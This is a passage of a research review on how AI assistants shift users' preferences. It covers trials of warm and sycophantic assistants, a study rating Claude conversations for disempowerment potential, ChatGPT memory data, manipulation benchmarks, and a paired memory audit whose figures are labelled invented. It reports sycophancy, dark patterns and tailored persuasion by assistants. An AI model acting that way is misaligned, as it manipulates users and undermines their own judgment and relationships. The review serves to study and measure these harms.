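| 4 weeks | Warmth | Kirk and colleagues | Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| 4 weeks | Memory | Kirk and colleagues | Seeing the assistant as a friend | +3.0 points out of 100 |

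Identical numbers in the last column can mean different things. Closeness in the DeepMind trial and the advice gap in the sycophancy trial both have a d of 0.19, but the closeness figure is the change per session, which adds up to about 0.76 between the first session and the fifth. The researchers also divided by different measures of spread. Ibrahim and colleagues used the variation between people, while Akbulut and colleagues used the variation that their model left unexplained after allowing for stable differences between people, which tends to make d larger.

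The two largest changes in choices come from studies that lasted ten minutes or less, but this doesn't mean that influence is strongest at the start. In both studies, people answered within minutes of the conversation and chose between options that meant little to them, such as an unnamed stranger or a company known only by a letter. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets suggest that such preferences are easy to change. Dana's preference between her brother and an assistant may be harder to change because it is based on a lifetime of experience.

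In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. They tired of the warm assistants and grew to like the distant ones. Companies that train models on reactions to single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people want warmth in the long run.

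Effects of 0.2 standard deviations are too small for most people to notice, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they can still matter when hundreds of millions use such systems.

### Learning about assistants or acquiring new wants

Some of these changes may reflect what people learned about the assistants. Others may reflect only a different standard or a more flattering presentation, and those are harder to defend.

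The best evidence of learning comes from the five-minute conversations. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had originally wanted a human now thought as highly of the AI's support as those who had chosen AI did before the conversation. Beliefs about emotional support were also among the best predictors of people's initial choice, so it is plausible that many people changed their choice because they had underestimated the AI.

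Participants learned only that an assistant instructed to be empathetic can be supportive for five minutes. They did not learn whether its advice would turn out well or what confiding in it for months would be like. Their ratings also depended on more than the assistant's behavior. People who had asked for an AI felt more empathy from it than those who had not, although a language model rated its replies to both groups as equally empathetic.

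The results of the month-long ChatGPT trial are consistent with both learning and habit. Participants who discussed non-personal topics had little chance to learn how well ChatGPT handles personal ones, and no chance to get into the habit of confiding in it. Either could explain why their preferences stayed the same. Researchers could have tested which by showing this group good examples of personal conversations and then asking about their preferences again.

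Learning is a weaker explanation for the drop in social satisfaction. Users of the sycophantic assistant saw other people about as much as users of the neutral one, and felt about as well understood by them, yet they were less satisfied. We would expect this if being understood so effortlessly by the assistant had raised their standard for human company. The effect was only a fifth of a point, but it is the closest these trials come to showing that an assistant changed what people want from each other.

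The narrower advice gap probably involves both. Users learned that talking to the sycophantic assistant felt good. In the researchers' analysis, feeling understood accounted for much of why users were more inclined to ask it for advice, while increased certainty did not. But an assistant that supports everyone's view would have made them feel understood even if they had expressed the opposite view, so users who concluded that it understood them may have been mistaken.

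Tailored arguments about stocks are the clearest case of shaping. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for without regard to the participant, and tailoring moved people toward whichever ranking that was. The AI could therefore use the same income and values to argue for opposite conclusions. If tailoring had helped people see which company suited their circumstances, people with similar circumstances should have moved toward similar rankings.

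Kirk and colleagues see another sign of shaping in how users' desire for the assistant diverged from their enjoyment of it. As the warm assistants became less engaging, their users grew sadder each week about conversations ending, and by the end they had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship than users of the distant ones. If people were just learning how much they enjoyed the assistant, we would expect their desire for it to fall as their enjoyment did. The researchers classified 23 percent of all participants as increasingly attached to an assistant they liked less and less. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a distant one, one more person would develop this pattern.

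This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The warm assistants were still somewhat more engaging at the end, so users had a reason to want more of them. Sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Many people would be a little sad when a pleasant evening class ended, without having become dependent on it.

### Whether the changes last

None of the trials with repeated use followed up with people after they stopped using the assistant. The final surveys came after the fifth session in the DeepMind trial, at the end of the third week in the sycophancy trial, and on day 28 in the ChatGPT trial. The four-week trial of warm and distant assistants also took its last measurements at the end of the trial. In the sycophancy trial, the advice gap stayed narrower for three weeks, but people were still using the assistant several times a week.

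A companion experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing persistence. In it, 1,506 other people talked to an assistant once and completed a final survey a month later. By then, neither the assistant's warmth nor personal topics had a significant effect on the intention to seek AI companionship. The researchers measured this intention only before the conversation and at the end of the month, so an effect may have faded or may never have existed. Either way, the result is weak evidence about habits that people build up over twenty sessions.

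Changes in belief can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which personalized conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the reduction held for two months. Those conversations gave people evidence they could remember and use again. A preference for confiding in an assistant may depend more on whether people keep doing it, or on whether friends are still available once they stop.

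So we don't know what Dana would do if her assistant disappeared. The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, but her preference for the assistant over her brother took about three months to form. In the ChatGPT trial, another survey a month after the daily reminders ended would have shown how much of the 12.8-point difference remained. It would have been most informative for participants who had also stopped using ChatGPT, but simply comparing them with everyone else could have been misleading, because people who give up an assistant probably liked it less to begin with.

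## What can conversation records and tests of models reveal?

Trials follow a few thousand people for a few weeks, while companies hold records of millions of ordinary conversations. These records show what people asked and how the assistant replied, but not what those people would have wanted without the assistant. Researchers can also send an assistant prepared requests to see how it behaves, though these tests don't show how people react to its replies.

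### Ratings of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form inaccurate beliefs, make inauthentic value judgments or act against their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

By their definition, a value judgment is inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide them across many situations. In their example, someone knows that a forest is ecologically important, but a conversation with an assistant pressures them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. The definition works best when the deeper values don't change. If the assistant changed those too, the new judgment would fit them and wouldn't count as inauthentic.

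Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion from none to severe. For value judgments, a severe rating means the user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
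|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations like Dana's carry more risk than average. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. When value judgments were at stake, Claude most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic". Users nearly always asked for these judgments, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back.

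To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time, though the latter is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Moderate potential for distorted value judgments was about ten times as common as severe potential, so if Claude had rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors alone could account for all the severe ratings. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The rates are useful as order-of-magnitude estimates.

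### Why potential is not change

Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are. They compare the situation to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. The patient could therefore end up with a treatment that doesn't suit them, but a good doctor prevents this. Similarly, someone who asks Claude for a moral verdict may get the one they would have reached anyway. A user who keeps asking for verdicts on minor matters can receive a mild rating even when Claude responds appropriately, so the ratings partly measure what users do.

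The researchers also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgments. The last result is only weak evidence that value judgments were not distorted, because the user would have to recognize the change and mention it in the same conversation. The researchers also had no genuine example of a distorted value judgment on which to test their detection method.

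Dana's conversations would probably have attracted little attention. The study rated each conversation separately, so it could not have detected her gradual move from her brother to the assistant. Its rules also don't count a reply as distorting values if it only validates a value judgment the user has already made. If Dana wrote that whoever caused the hurt should apologize first, and the assistant agreed, the reply would not count, although such replies helped entrench her preference for waiting. It would count if the assistant added that her sister was selfish. Agreeing with Dana about who started the fight could count as distorting her beliefs, but not her values. The figures for value judgments therefore leave out much of the entrenchment that matters here.

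### User ratings and a rising trend

The researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have made judgments or acted against their own values, but this partly follows from the method, because the researchers looked for regret as one of the signs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

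These ratings suggest that users often like such conversations, but they don't show that users would have liked a more careful reply less, or that Anthropic's training rewards disempowering replies. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and sampled 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones, though picking by raw thumbs-ups might have raised it.

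The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or perhaps better models made fewer basic mistakes, so emotional conversations made up a larger share of those that people rated. We can't tell from the records which of these explanations is right.

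### What ChatGPT had stored

An assistant's memory is another kind of record. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of them had a total of 2,050 saved memories.

ChatGPT created 96 percent of these entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "save". They would probably have missed Dana's request, "keep your answers short and warm", because it contains no such term, so the true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower.

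GPT-4o classified about 52 percent of the entries as containing psychological information. Of those, 73 percent recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, so roughly 38 percent of all entries (0.52 × 0.73) described something the user wanted. Dash and colleagues treat desires as fairly durable, an assumption that fits a career goal better than Dana's wish for an apology.

The study also reports that 84 percent of memories are grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. GPT-4o separately classified 77 percent of the memories as direct statements or paraphrases, 14 percent as logical inferences and 9 percent as having weak or no support. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

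Even a faithful memory can be one-sided. The note "sister started the fight" could be entirely in Dana's own words and get a perfect score. Or suppose the sisters had ten calls in the months before the quarrel. Seven went well, but Dana told the assistant only about the three that didn't. Every note about those calls could be accurate, but together they would describe a relationship in which every call goes badly.

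An auditor would have to compare the notes with what the assistant left out. Dash and colleagues did something similar to study privacy. They built imitations of ChatGPT's memory system and ran them on messages from which ChatGPT had stored nothing. The same technique could recover kind remarks about Dana's sister that never became notes, but not the seven good calls, because Dana never mentioned them.

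ChatGPT's memory has changed since these users' entries were saved. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) described an upgrade that let ChatGPT draw on all past chats as well as saved notes, and the background process that OpenAI introduced in 2026 goes further. The percentages therefore describe an earlier list of notes, not all the information ChatGPT can now use about a user. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, extracted memories from the data of more than 1,200 users and warns that deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memory it produced. If Dana deleted her chats from the week of the quarrel, the accusation might stay in ChatGPT's memory without its context.

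### Tests for manipulation and support for agency

Benchmarks give many models the same prompts. *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), tests for dark patterns, such as fostering a false sense of friendship or favoring the developer's own products. *HumanAgencyBench* tests six behaviors that Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) think help people direct their own lives. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), combines measures of both helpful and harmful behavior from 26 benchmarks.

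| Benchmark | Prompts | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | 660 single prompts designed to elicit dark patterns | Three language models mark each pattern as present or absent | Present in 48% of replies from 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | 3,000 single prompts | A language model deducts points from 10 | Averages of 24% to 42% for the six behaviors, across 25 models up to GPT-5 |
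| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated users | A language model judges 809 measures | Ten models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of tests and avoided harm in 53.1% |

None of these percentages estimates how often ordinary users encounter the behavior. In one DarkBench prompt, a lonely person who has had a terrible day asks the chatbot to be a friend, and a reply that encourages the friendship can count as a dark pattern. The sycophancy prompts promote conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. Models failed only 13 percent of these prompts, but a model that rejects such claims may still take Dana's side against her sister. The tests also left out memory and the standing instructions that companies add to their products.

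Replies are hard to score reliably, even though the results are reported as precise figures. One DarkBench judge's agreement with human raters on sycophancy was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters also disagree with one another. In a study of 900 replies for HumanAgencyBench, the main judge agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people did. For ImpactBench, the majority of expert reviewers agreed with the judge in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed.

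HumanAgencyBench's test of value manipulation comes closest to preference shaping. Simulated users state an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional gain, such as money. A model scores well if it helps them follow the odd value. Anthropic's models had the best overall results on the benchmark but did worst on this test, averaging 25.1 percent. It is debatable whether urging someone to consider the money is manipulation or good advice. A model could also do well on this test by following every stated wish without question, and Dana's trouble began when her assistant followed a wish she had stated.

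Scores also go out of date quickly. On a test of whether models decline to become a user's companion or personal adviser, three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 percent. A buyer who relied on the older results would have badly misjudged Sonnet 4, and today's models are several generations newer still.

### A paired audit of Dana's assistant

An auditor could test how stored notes affect the advice Dana gets by sending the assistant the same request many times and changing only its memory. The request might be, "My sister will be at the family holiday. What should I do before then?" *PersistBench* suggests that the request shouldn't hint at the bias under study and that between 30 and 50 percent of the stored notes should be irrelevant.

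The auditor would first list the reasonable options, such as calling, writing, waiting for an apology or asking her brother to mediate. People who can't see the memory would then score each reply. These invented results show how many of 100 replies per version had each feature.

| Memory | Omits calling the sister | Treats the sister as at fault | Recommends waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 15 | 20 |
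| Unrelated notes only | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| Adds "prefers short, warm answers" | 45 | 28 | 27 |
| Adds "sister started the fight" | 18 | 64 | 48 |
| Adds both notes | 52 | 75 | 60 |
| Adds both, but with "Dana started the fight" | 47 | 6 | 9 |

The unrelated notes are the best comparison because they come with the same instruction to personalize, which can itself increase agreement. Compared with them, the note about style raises omissions by 33 points (45 − 12), and the note about the quarrel raises agreement by 42 points (64 − 22). With 100 replies per version, the margin of error on a difference is at most 14 points, so both effects are clear, but the 7-point rise in agreement from unrelated notes alone could be chance.

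Short answers have to leave something out. The auditor could separate the effect of the note from that of brevity by also asking for three sentences with memory off. If those replies usually mention calling, brevity alone doesn't explain the omission.

Some changes in advice are appropriate. If Dana started the fight, suggesting that she apologize would be sensible, so the auditor should judge whether the assistant used each note appropriately, as *MemSyco-Bench* does. The auditor could also rewrite the note as "on the night of the quarrel, Dana said that her sister started it". A careful assistant should then become less certain about who was at fault. In another version of the test, the auditor could replace the notes with the original chats. *Recalling Too Well* found more sycophancy with memory systems than with the chat history, and traced a substantial part of the increase to the step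 that extracts notes.

The auditor could also test whether the assistant accepts false memories, as *OP-Bench* (2026) does. Dana might refer to the day her sister admitted everything, though the assistant has no record of such an admission. An assistant that pretended to remember it would add to her case against her sister.

Only the memory differs in a paired audit, so the audit shows whether memory changes the replies. It doesn't show whether Dana would follow those replies, which would take a randomized trial. Outsiders may struggle to run the audit on a commercial assistant. They can edit a saved note, but to change what the assistant draws from past chats, they would have to recreate months of conversation.

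### Simulated users

A language model playing Dana could have those conversations in an afternoon. Researchers could also copy the simulated Dana on the night of the quarrel and give each copy a different assistant, or none. The copy without an assistant would provide a baseline that no real person can. Such simulations are good for finding faults that appear only after many exchanges. *CogManip* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks still rely mainly on single turns, and even ImpactBench's conversations stop after six turns.

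But a simulated Dana changes her mind only as the underlying model predicts. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) urges caution because social scientists have identified flaws in this kind of simulation. ImpactBench's developers had experts rate how realistic their simulated users were, but a simulated user can sound like Dana without changing her mind the way Dana would. A stricter check would give simulated users the starting answers of people in a completed trial and test whether their answers then change as the participants' did in every arm.

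*AI Watchdog* (2026) uses human participants and controls the manipulation instead. Participants plan a trip or research a presentation with an assistant that the researchers have instructed to use a dark pattern at five fixed points. After each dark pattern, the participant makes a choice that shows whether the manipulation worked. The tasks last only 13 or 15 turns, which is long enough to change which brand someone picks but probably too short to change whom they confide in.
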